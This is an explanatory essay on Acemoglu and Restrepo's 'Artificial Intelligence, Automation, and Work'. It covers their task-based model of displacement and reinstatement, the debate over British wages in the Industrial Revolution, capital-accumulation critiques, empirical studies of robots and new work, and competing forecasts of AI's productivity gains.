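# Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Work": the model, the evidence and the case against excessive automation

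## What economists assumed about machines and wages before the chapter

"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Work" is a book chapter about what happens to wages and employment when machines take over work that people used to do. It was written by the economists Daron Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University. It first circulated in January 2018 as a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018). A year later it was published as chapter 8, pages 197 to 236, of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019).

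The volume grew out of the NBER's first conference on the economics of AI, held in Toronto in September 2017. The organizers asked about 30 leading economists to think back to 1995, when the internet was about to transform industries but nobody set a research agenda for the next twenty years, and to set such an agenda for AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in their *Introduction* that the book also includes a few papers that were not presented in Toronto. This chapter is probably one of them, since the conference program, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists neither Acemoglu nor Restrepo.

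The chapter summarizes a framework that Acemoglu and Restrepo had been developing for a couple of years. The framework was meant to replace the usual way economists modeled technology, and it is easiest to understand by comparison with that approach.

### The standard production function

A wage is the price of a worker's time. The rental rate of capital is the price of using a machine for the same time: what a firm would pay to hire it or, if the firm owns it, the interest and wear that it costs. The labor share is the part of national income, or of an industry's value added, that goes to workers. If a country earns $900 billion and $600 billion of that is pay, its labor share is two-thirds. A production function is a formula for how much output a given amount of labor and capital yields, and the usual one is

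Y = F(AL, BK)

Here Y is output, L the number of workers, and K the stock of machines and buildings. Technology enters only through A and B. When A goes up by 10 percent, each worker counts as 1.1 workers in everything that workers do. An increase in B does the same for capital.

Firms in a competitive market hire until the last worker adds as much to output as that worker costs, so the wage equals what the last worker adds. If B rises while the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed, the effect is the same as giving the workforce more machines. Each worker then adds more to output, and the wage rises. A 1 percent rise in B raises the wage by s/σ percent, which is always positive. Here s is capital's share of income, and σ is the "elasticity of substitution", which measures how readily firms swap machines for people when one becomes more expensive relative to the other.

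A rise in A has two opposing effects on the wage. Each worker produces more, but the same machines are spread over more effective labor, which makes each unit of that labor less valuable. If s is capital's share, the wage changes by 1 − s/σ percent for each 1 percent rise in A. When s is one-third, wages fall only if σ is below one-third, meaning firms find it very hard to replace one input with the other. In the common textbook case, σ is 1, so a 1 percent rise in A raises the wage by two-thirds of a percent and a 1 percent rise in B raises it by one-third. Output per worker grows by the same amounts, and the labor share does not change.

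So an economist who thought in terms of F(AL, BK) would normally expect progress to raise wages, and would argue mostly about how much.

Acemoglu and Restrepo object that this poorly describes a machine that takes over a task. The power loom moved weaving from people to capital, rather than making handloom weavers better at weaving or existing machines better at what they already did. In the formula, the function F itself changes while A and B may stay the same, and the algebra above no longer guarantees anything about wages. It omits the loss of demand for labor in the task the machine has taken over, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect.

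### From factors to tasks

Task models of production predate Acemoglu and Restrepo's work. In these models, output requires many separate pieces of work. A person can do each piece, and so can a machine once someone has invented it. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) credits the economist David Champernowne with the first such model, in 1961.

Later work built on Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), which studied inventions that save labor but need more capital. A firm adopts one only if the machine costs less than the worker it replaces, so wages have to be high enough. Only countries that are already productive mechanize, which widens the gap between them and the rest. Wages still rise in this model because each remaining worker has more capital to work with and so adds more to output. Higher wages then make the next round of machines worth buying.

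Zeira later acknowledged that in his model, the labor share falls toward zero as machines take over more tasks and no new ones appear for people. In the simplest case, where every task takes an equal and fixed share of spending, the labor share equals the fraction of tasks that people still perform. The model also allows no growth beyond what extra capital and labor account for, though measured economies do have such growth.

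Labor economists came to tasks through their work on wage inequality. According to Autor (2022), *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, they began with an "education race", in which technology raises the demand for educated workers and schools try to supply enough of them. They then moved to a model of task polarization, and later to a race between automation and reinstatement. The polarization model owes much to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. The three argued that computers replace people in routine tasks such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in tasks that call for problem-solving or complex communication.

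Acemoglu and Autor turned this into a general model in 2011. Workers have low, medium or high skills, and each group does the tasks in which it has the greatest relative advantage. When machines take over tasks in the middle, medium-skill workers must move into other tasks, and their wage can fall even though total output grows, which is hard to get from the standard function.

Earlier work still did not explain why people had not run out of tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, offered an explanation by letting inventors create new tasks for labor as well as automate old ones. (The American Economic Review published the paper in 2018 as "The Race between Man and Machine".) Which kind of invention they pursue depends on prices. Automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive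 to create new tasks for people. The economy can therefore settle on a path where the two kinds of invention keep pace, but if using capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task in the model.

At about the same time, Nakamura and Zeira also kept the labor share above zero by continuously adding new labor tasks. Unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, theirs keeps old tasks as new ones arrive. With that and a few other restrictions, they find that unemployment caused by automation shrinks toward zero over time.

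### Two facts from history

A theory of automation must first fit the fact that two centuries of automation have not steadily eroded the labor share. Nakamura and Zeira cite the finding, most famously made by Nicholas Kaldor in 1961, that the share is fairly stable across countries and over time, at around two-thirds. It has declined in recent decades but remains far above zero. Zeira's original model does not fit this evidence. The standard function with σ equal to 1 does, but only because it holds the share constant whatever happens to technology.

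The second fact, which is harder for optimists to explain, is that British wages stagnated for a long time during the Industrial Revolution while the economy grew. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, at first believed that machinery would help workers but later changed his mind. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think he probably did so because of automation in textiles. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, but cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades.

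The economy-wide evidence comes mainly from Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), named after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but the real wage rose by only 12 percent, with no growth from 1800 to 1830. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 percent compared with 90 percent, and by 1900 the labor share had returned to its late-eighteenth-century level.

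Acemoglu and Restrepo put the wage stagnation at about eighty years, which is at the long end of the range of estimates. Allen places it in the first half of the nineteenth century. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, a later survey by Allen (2021), shows the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840.

The pause does not clearly count against the standard function. Allen explains it with a function of that kind, with land added, in which technology makes all labor more productive. Such a function can produce flat wages if σ is low enough. In the two-factor formula above, when σ is about equal to capital's share, a rise in A increases output but leaves the wage unchanged. In Allen's account, new technology raised the demand for capital, profits surged, and owners invested them. Once the capital stock had caught up, around the middle of the century, wages began to follow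 productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson explain the recovery differently. They argue that automation raises wages only when new tasks come with it or other sectors hire many more people, and that workers also need enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Both explanations fit the turn in the wage series, so the series cannot be used to choose between them. Other historians attribute the pause to events that had little to do with machines, such as bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846.

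Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, replied directly to Acemoglu and Restrepo and to the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who had all drawn on Allen's account as a possible precedent for AI. The disagreement is partly about how much wages rose. Charles Feinstein's index, the source of the 12 percent figure, shows the smallest rise of those in the table. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, find a much larger one. They use payments to workers hired by the year and argue that estimates based on day wages understate incomes in this period.

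| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data used by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's series for laborers, reproduced in slides on the Bank of England's website, also shows real wages stagnating, but for a shorter time. With 1760 set at 100, the real wage is 99.8 in 1810 and 151.8 by 1850. Allen finds Clark's wage data unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either Clark's data or those of Humphries and Weisdorf.

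Crafts's main argument does not need the optimistic series anyway. It keeps the earnings data behind Allen's result and changes the prices. To find out how workers lived, one divides money wages by the cost of what workers bought. To find the labor share, one has to divide by the price of what the economy produced:

labor share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ (output per worker)

The two price indexes diverged because Britain's manufactures, especially cotton cloth, fell in price much faster than the goods workers bought. With the right index, Crafts finds that the labor share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen's series falls to 44.4 percent. Capital did gain, but at the expense of landowners. Productivity growth was slow too. By 1820, fifty years into the Industrial Revolution, output per worker had risen by only about 16 percent and real wages by about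 12 percent. Crafts regards even this small rise as a good result, because population was growing at over 1 percent a year, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without wages falling. The journal version, Crafts (2022), *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, makes the same argument.

This seems a serious correction. Most of these series show workers' living standards improving very slowly for at least two generations, and anyone who argues that technology reliably raises wages has to explain that. It is much less certain that machines shifted income from labor to capital in the same years. A theory in which machines replaced people without saving much money would fit slow productivity growth but not a steady labor share.

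### The false dichotomy

People have long predicted that machines would leave workers without jobs. Nakamura and Zeira cite the Luddites, the English artisans who rebelled against the textile mills between 1811 and 1817, and a New York Times article titled "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", published in February 1928, when American unemployment was 4.2 percent. By the mid-2010s, people were worrying again, now about robots and AI.

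Acemoglu and Restrepo thought the public debate presented a false choice between two camps. One camp expects the end of work. The other, which includes many economists, reasons that earlier waves of technology eventually raised the demand for labor and that this one will too. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) opens with the same two positions.

In their 2016 column *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo object that the first camp usually gives no clear reason why new technologies should affect work differently from old ones. Even in Zeira's model, where the labor share goes to zero, wages rise throughout. The second camp has the long-run record on its side but no good explanation for it. If wages rose after 1840 because new kinds of work appeared, the record is reassuring only as long as such work keeps appearing, and an economist using F(AL,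 BK) could not tell from the model that it had stopped. Long-run gains also do little for workers in the decades before them, which could be a whole working life for a weaver in 1800.

Acemoglu and Restrepo wanted a model in which machines could either raise or lower wages. The effect would depend on how much more cheaply the machine does a task than the worker did, and on whether new tasks for people make up for the ones they lose.

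## The chapter's model: how automation can raise output and lower wages

The chapter uses a simple version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework. An economy makes one final good by combining many tasks, with a fixed number of workers and a fixed stock of machines. The results depend heavily on the stock of machines being fixed.

### Tasks, wages and the labor share

The tasks lie along a line from N − 1 to N, so a stretch of length 0.01 always holds one percent of them. People's advantage over machines is greater for tasks closer to N. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the rest. Automation is an increase in I.

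Total output Y depends on how much of each task the economy produces, written y(x) for the task at point x:

ln Y = sum of ln y(x) over all tasks from N − 1 to N

(Strictly, this is an integral.) With this formula, known as Cobb–Douglas, firms spend the same amount on every task. When a task gets cheaper, they buy proportionately more of it, so their total spending on it does not change.

As in the simplest case of Zeira's model, the labor share is therefore the fraction of tasks that people do, which here is N − I. With L workers earning a wage W,

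W × L = (N − I) × Y, and therefore W = (N − I) × Y / L

While N and I stay put, this is the textbook case with σ equal to 1. Automation changes the fraction itself.

The wage is thus the fraction of tasks that people do, multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the fraction and raises output per worker. To see which change is larger, take the task at point I. Suppose one worker produces γL units of it and one machine produces γM units, and the machine rents for R. A unit then costs W/γL with labor and R/γM with a machine. For a small rise in I,

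change in ln W per unit rise in I = −1/(N − I) + ln[(W/γL) / (R/γM)]

The term −1/(N − I) is the displacement effect. The logarithm is the productivity effect, the rise in demand for labor when lower costs make the economy richer. Firms still spend the same amount on the task, so if the machine halves the task's cost, they get twice as much of it, and ln Y rises by ln 2 times the fraction of tasks involved. Displaced workers also raise output in the tasks they move to, but spreading the machines over more tasks lowers output in the tasks machines already did. For a small change, these two adjustments cancel.

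No firm would install a machine that costs more than the worker it replaces, so the productivity effect is never negative. Unlike the displacement effect, though, it can be very close to zero.

### One more percent of tasks

Suppose people do 60 percent of the tasks, so the labor share is 0.60, and machines take over another one percent of all tasks. Displacement cuts the wage by 0.01/0.60, or 1.67 percent. If the machine costs 10 percent less than labor, the productivity effect adds back 0.11 percent, and the wage falls by 1.56 percent. If labor costs ten times as much as the machine, the productivity effect is 2.30 percent, and the wage rises by 0.64 percent. The two effects balance when labor costs about 5.3 times as much as the machine.

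Acemoglu and Restrepo call the machine that is 10 percent cheaper a "so-so" technology. So-so automation is just cheap enough for firms to adopt, so it displaces workers but adds little to productivity. An example would be a self-service checkout that costs a supermarket almost as much as the cashier did. Contrary to a common fear, a highly productive machine is better for wages in the model than a so-so one that takes over the same task.

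The break-even point is high enough that a machine could cut the cost of a task by 80 percent and still lower the wage, so a "so-so" technology can save a lot of money. The break-even point rises as people have fewer tasks left, because each further loss is a larger part of what remains. It is about 3.5 when the labor share is 0.80 and about 12 when the share is 0.40.

The labor share falls from 0.60 to 0.59 whatever the machine costs. Even in the tenfold case, wages rise by only 0.64 percent, while output per worker grows by 2.30 percent.

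### What can offset displacement

The extra demand for labor can appear in other industries, because customers who pay less for one product have more to spend on others, some of which people produce. It can also appear in the industry that automates if demand there responds strongly to lower costs. The chapter's example is bank tellers. Automated teller machines (ATMs) took over much of the cash handling, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, where tellers did more of the work that ATMs could not do, as the economist James Bessen documented. According to figures quoted by CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, US teller employment grew from around 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 by 2010, while banks installed about 400,000 ATMs.

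The example is less convincing now, because cheaper branches created work for tellers only as long as banks wanted more branches. The number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and then fell by roughly 20,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035.

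Displacement also leads to capital accumulation. When machines take over more tasks, demand for machines rises, which raises their rental rate, R. In the example with the 10 percent saving, R rises by about 2.6 percent. That makes investment more attractive, and each new machine raises output, which increases demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. A capital stock about 3.9 percent larger would return the wage to its original level.

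Improving the machines in tasks that are already automated has the same effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the deepening of automation. No worker loses a task, so there is a productivity effect without displacement. If machines do 40 percent of the tasks and become one percent more productive in all of them, output and wages both rise by 0.4 percent. The chapter's example is the diesel tractor, which replaced horse-drawn plows, reapers and harvesters. US farm productivity and wages rose from the 1930s, as tractors spread. The example is imperfect because a tractor also let one person farm more land, but much of what tractors replaced was horses.

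More or better machines raise wages in proportion to output, so the labor share stays at N − I and does not return to 0.60.

### New tasks

For the share to recover in this model, N has to rise. New tasks are newly created work in which people have an advantage over machines. In nineteenth-century Britain they included the work of engineers, machinists, repairmen, conductors and managers. Since the line of tasks has a fixed length, a new task at the top replaces the one at the bottom, which a machine was doing. For a small rise in N,

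change in ln W per unit rise in N = 1/(N − I) + ln(cost of the old task by machine / cost of the new task by labor)

The term 1/(N − I) is the reinstatement effect, the reverse of displacement. It raises the demand for labor and the labor share because people do more of the economy's tasks. The logarithm is again a productivity effect, which is positive when the new task is worth adopting. With a labor share of 0.60, new tasks amounting to one percent of the total raise wages by 1.67 percent before any productivity gain.

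The labor share is stable when new tasks for people appear as fast as machines take over old ones (dN = dI). Displacement and reinstatement then cancel and only the productivity gains remain, so wages grow in line with output per worker. Nothing in this version of the model makes the two rates equal, and whether they have been equal in practice has to be measured.

Acemoglu and Restrepo credit one exception to their colleagues Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the next chapter of the same volume. In this exception, the labor share can hold up without any new tasks. It requires dropping the assumption that spending on each task is constant. Suppose instead that tasks are complements, meaning that firms need some of each and cannot easily make do with more of one and less of another. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and a worker and a machine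 each produce one unit,

capital share / labor share = (β / (1 − β))^(1 − ρ) × (K / L)^ρ

where ρ is a negative number that measures how hard it is to substitute one task for another. Automation raises β, which raises capital's share. But capital also accumulates, and because ρ is negative, a higher K/L lowers capital's share. Automated tasks become so cheap that they take up less and less of total spending, and more of it goes to the few things that only people can do.

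Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one-third. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still receive about two-thirds of national income. This outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and they say economists do not know enough to predict which will be faster.

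### When capital catches up

A more serious problem with the argument that so-so automation threatens wages is that the effect depends on how much capital grows. If capital is fixed, a machine that is 10 percent cheaper than labor lowers the wage. But if capital grows until its rental rate returns to its original level, the same machine raises the average wage, as does any other machine that saves money.

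Herbert Simon, better known as a pioneer of AI, published the argument in 1965, as Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) recounts. Suppose a unit of output sells for 1 and takes a hours of labor and b units of capital. Competition drives price down to cost:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Here w is the wage and r the interest rate. A better technique makes the left side less than 1 at the old wage and interest rate. Firms expand and compete for workers until cost equals price again. If r does not change, w has to rise. This holds whether the technique saves labor or capital. The exception Simon saw was that a technique needing more capital per unit of output could make capital scarce and push up interest rates sharply.

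Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, rediscovered the result and extended it to any number of goods and types of worker. They assume constant returns to scale, perfect competition and a constant interest rate. Better technology then raises the average real wage, provided that investment goods such as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show them becoming cheaper. Even if they become relatively more expensive, at least one type of worker must gain. In the abstract of the published version (2019), Caselli and Manning are a little more cautious and call it "unlikely" that wages fall for all workers. The intuition is that people can make more machines, so in the long run labor is the only input in fixed supply and the gains go to labor.

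The size of the gain comes from an accounting rule that holds under competition and constant returns:

productivity gain = labor share × wage growth + capital share × growth in the rental rate

In the example, the machine that is 10 percent cheaper raises productivity by 0.11 percent. If the rental rate ends up unchanged, wages must grow by that amount divided by 0.60, or about 0.18 percent. This requires the capital stock to grow by about 4.3 percent. The first 3.9 percent only reverses the initial wage loss, so wages do not exceed their original level until about nine-tenths of the investment is complete.

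| Cost of the machine, compared with labor | Wage change, capital fixed | Wage change, rental rate restored | Labor share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% cheaper | −1.56% | +0.18% | 0.59 |
| 30% cheaper | −1.31% | +0.59% | 0.59 |
| 81% cheaper (about break-even) | 0 | +2.8% | 0.59 |
| 90% cheaper | +0.64% | +3.8% | 0.59 |

So in the chapter's model, automation still lowers the labor share once capital accumulates, but it may no longer lower the average wage. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) point out in *Uneven Growth* that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work, too, automation must raise the average wage if the supply of capital is perfectly elastic.

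That conclusion could fail for several reasons. The simplest is that Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting and do not model the years in between. Allen attributed the pause in British wages to such a delay, while owners built up capital. Technology could also weaken competition and let firms raise their margins. Or the owners of some other input in fixed supply, such as a rare mineral needed for robots, could collect the gains. Caselli and Manning also discuss robots that are identical to people or better. Labor would then no longer be scarce, and in their model wages would fall to zero, but so would all prices.

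Moll and colleagues, including Restrepo, question the chapter's assumption of a constant interest rate. In their model, households sometimes lose or use up their wealth, so some are always rebuilding their savings from wages. People will hold more capital relative to their pay only if it earns a permanently higher return. Automation raises that return, and owners earn the increase on all their capital, including what they already owned.

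Their numerical example is modelled on the United States after 1980. Automation raises capital's share of income from 34.5 percent to 43 percent by 2014 and cuts the cost of the affected tasks by 30 percent, which raises productivity by 2.5 percent. In the long run, output rises by 11 percent and the return to wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. The average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 and still 1 percent lower in the long run. The accounting rule implies that wages would have risen by about 4 percent if the return to wealth had gone back to its old level. The supply of capital in the example is fairly responsive, so the fall in wages does not depend on an extreme assumption about that supply.

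It is harder to establish whether returns rose. Interest rates on government bonds fell over the period, but Moll and colleagues argue that the relevant measure is the return on investors' whole portfolios, which they estimate rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980. That rise fits their account, but greater market power could also have raised profits. Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, accepts that a rising cost of capital could lower wages, but adds that the problem for workers would then be too little investment rather than too much.

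A permanent fall in the average wage therefore seems possible, but the chapter's basic model doesn't establish it. Losses that last for years or fall on particular groups require much weaker assumptions. They can arise when workers are unable to move to other work, or when they lose jobs that paid more than they could earn elsewhere.

### Workers with few tasks to move to

So far every worker could do every human task. The chapter also considers a mismatch between workers' skills and the work available. High-skill workers can do all the tasks that machines cannot. Low-skill workers can do only those between I and some point S, and they earn less. Each group's wage is then its own fraction of the tasks times output, divided by the number of workers in the group:

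low-skill wage = (S − I) × Y / number of low-skill workers

high-skill wage = (N − S) × Y / number of high-skill workers

A rise in I takes tasks only from low-skill workers and widens the gap between the two wages, measured in logarithms, by 1/(S − I) per unit. The effect is larger when low-skill workers have fewer tasks, because displaced workers have to crowd into the tasks that remain. Automating another 1 percent of all tasks widens the gap by about 3.3 percent if low-skill workers do 30 percent of all tasks, and by about 10 percent if they do only 10 percent.

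Capital accumulation does not prevent low-skill wages from falling. If the machine is 10 percent cheaper than low-skill labor and each skill group does 30 percent of the tasks, then once the rental rate returns to its old level, high-skill wages are up by about 1.8 percent and low-skill wages are down by about 1.5 percent. The average wage still rises by 0.18 percent, as Caselli and Manning's result implies.

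They argue that in the longer run, if people can move freely between occupations, relative wages cannot diverge for long and every type of worker gains from better technology. Manning offers some evidence for this from US occupations between 1980 and 2012. Employment in these occupations changed enormously, but an occupation that grew by 10 percent more than another saw its relative wage rise by only about half a percent, and by even less when larger occupations are given more weight. Manning calls this suggestive rather than definitive. An influx of workers into an occupation also holds its wage down, which would make the link between employment growth and wages look weak even if moving were difficult. And much of the movement comes from young people choosing different careers, which does little to help a displaced 50-year-old worker.

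New tasks may not help that worker either. In the chapter's model, they appear at the top of the line, beyond S, where only high-skill workers can do them. The labor share recovers, but the reinstatement effect benefits only high-skill workers, and the wage gap widens again. Low-skill workers gain only through higher output. That gain is smaller when skilled workers are scarce, because their high wages make the new tasks expensive.

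## What measurement has shown, from postwar industry to the AI of 2026

No statistical office counts tasks, so economists have to infer displacement and reinstatement from other data. In their 2019 paper *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate both from changes in the labor shares of US industries since 1947.

### Estimates from labor shares

Acemoglu and Restrepo start from the wage bill, the total amount that employers pay for labor, which equals value added times the labor share (the fraction of value added paid to workers). They divide its growth into four parts. The first is the productivity effect. The second, the composition effect, comes from activity moving between industries with different labor shares. The third, the substitution effect, comes from changes in wages relative to the cost of capital, which alter the labor share within an industry. The rest of the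 change in an industry's labor share is the change in the task content of production, meaning how the industry's tasks are divided between labor and capital.

The chapter's simple model has no substitution effect because firms in it spend a fixed amount on every task. The 2019 paper drops that assumption. For small changes,

change in ln(labor share) = (1 − σ) × (1 − labor share) × change in ln(wage / rental rate) + effect of task content

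Here the wage and the rental rate are adjusted for how productive workers and machines are in the tasks they already do. Suppose σ is 0.8, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly use, and an industry's labor share is 0.60. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, the labor share should rise slightly, to about 0.605. If the labor share falls to 0.57 instead, the change in task content must have lowered it by about 5.9 percent.

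Acemoglu and Restrepo average the change in each industry's task content over five years. They count a fall as displacement and a rise as reinstatement, then add up the results across industries.

| United States, change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Displacement and reinstatement combined | −0.01% | −0.35% |

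For four decades after World War II, new tasks almost exactly offset those lost to automation. After 1987 they offset only half, and the net loss over thirty years was about 10 percent of labor demand.

Annual growth of the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points, and the shift in task content accounts for only 0.34 points of that. Most of the rest comes from slower productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that so-so automation contributed to that too, but productivity can slow for many other reasons, and the decomposition cannot separate them.

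The method also assumes that in any five-year period an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. That is often wrong. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced demand for corporate librarians while creating work for web designers. If both happened in the same industry, the estimates would show only the difference. Displacement and reinstatement are therefore probably larger than the table shows, although the combined figure is unaffected.

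A more serious weakness is that labor shares can fall for reasons unrelated to machines. A firm that faces less competition can raise its markup, the margin between price and cost, and keep more of its value added as profit. An employer with few rivals for its workers can hold down their pay. In both cases the method would show displacement where none occurred. Acemoglu and Restrepo check their estimates against separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries, which support their interpretation. Markups seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but they could well distort its size.

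### Robots and the places that use them

Studies of a single technology avoid part of this problem. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studies industrial robots, which work without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding or painting. It compares US commuting zones, areas where most people live and work.

For each zone, they calculate a score by combining its mix of industries before robots spread with the later growth of robots in each industry. A zone that depended on car plants gets a high score whether or not its own plants bought robots. They measure robot growth in European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, because American purchases might reflect some other trouble in an American industry, such as worsening labor relations, and European purchases are less likely to.

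One more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure. Each robot eliminates about six jobs, including jobs in shops and construction that depended on factory workers' spending. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere can buy cheaper goods and receive some of the profits. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for this, one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42 percent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on their model of trade between zones.

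The design would fail if something else had hurt the same industries in both Europe and America. But the exposed zones were not already diverging from the others between 1970 and 1990, and the results do not depend on the car industry. Investment in other kinds of capital and in information technology was not associated with similar losses, which fits the chapter's distinction between machines that take over tasks and investment in general. The total effect was modest because the US stock of robots grew by only about one per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007.

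Results from other countries are more mixed. A column on the economics website VoxEU cites a study of 17 countries by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in which robots raised productivity and wages with virtually no effect on total employment. It also cites research on Germany that found no change in total employment but a shift in jobs from manufacturing to business services. The losses found in the United States therefore do not seem to occur wherever robots are adopted.

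According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Acemoglu's robot results conflict with newer research in which a shortage of young workers leads to labor-saving technology and higher productivity. The chapter's model can accommodate both. When workers are scarce and expensive, replacing a worker saves more money, so the productivity effect is larger.

### Why firms that automate can hire more

Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the American results. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) compares Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots with similar firms that did not, using a survey of about 1,900 manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016. Within four years, adopters produced 20 to 25 percent more and employed about 10 percent more people. Labor's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, while the average wage did not change.

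Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, find much the same in France. Of 55,390 manufacturing firms, only 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Their hours worked rose by 10.9 percent relative to other firms.

Firms that buy robots can add jobs while employment in their industry falls, because robots lower their costs and let them take customers from competitors. In France, when robot adoption among a firm's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, its own employment fell by 2.5 percent. In an industry where adoption rose by 20 points, about the sample average, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that job gains at adopters raised industry employment by 0.7 percent and losses at competitors lowered it by 3.9 percent, for a net fall of 3.2 percent. In Spain, firms without robots lost 10 percent of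 their jobs when robot users' share of industry sales went from zero to half.

So a manager may be right that the firm automated and then hired, but that is weak evidence of how automation affects workers as a whole. The French calculation does not give the national effect either, because it leaves out jobs that cheaper goods might create in other industries. Firms that expected to grow may also have been more likely to buy robots.

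The French data also help with the question about markups. The labor share in manufacturing fell by 0.93 percentage points over the five years, although it rose in the average firm, because large firms with declining labor shares carried so much weight. Robot adopters account for about 80 percent of that effect, leaving about 20 percent for other explanations, including market power. This is reassuring for the 2019 method, although the data cover one country and a short period.

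### Where new work came from

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measure new work by tracking new job titles in US census records from 1940 to 2018, instead of using labor shares. They find that most people now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

To find out where new work comes from, they compare the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They count a patent as automation if it resembles what workers do. They count it as augmentation if it resembles what an occupation produces, because it may make the product better or more varied and create a need for new expertise. Of the two, only augmentation patents lead to new work. Demand also matters. New work appeared more slowly in occupations that lost demand to Chinese imports, and faster where an aging or growing population raised demand.

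Between 1940 and 1980, new work was mostly in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then it has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The chapter's model, in which only high-skill workers can do new tasks, fits the new professional work but not the new service work.

Both before and after 1980, augmentation raised the demand for labor in an occupation and automation lowered it. Automation's negative effect has grown since 1980 while augmentation's positive effect has not, so Autor and colleagues tentatively suggest that automation may be outpacing augmentation. This is probably the best independent support for the 2019 decomposition, because markups cannot explain the appearance of new job titles.

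### Forecasts for AI

Machines can now do complex reasoning and abstract problem-solving, which the chapter listed among the skills they could not take over. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the main open problems in optimization, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof passed the proof checker Lean, as the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

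The model needs only some boundary between the tasks machines can and cannot do, not that particular list. The boundary has moved further than Acemoglu and Restrepo expected, though that does not show how soon output will be affected. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) estimates the ten-year gain in total factor productivity, the growth in output beyond what extra labor and capital explain. The estimate multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving in those tasks. Both the share and the average saving are products of two other numbers.

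Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs in those tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The gap is almost tenfold, and the first row accounts for the largest part of it. Acemoglu's figure comes from a study of which tasks language models could speed up. Aghion and Bunel's comes from a study of which human abilities AI could match, and they make the generous assumption that the exposed share of tasks is similar to the exposed share of GDP.

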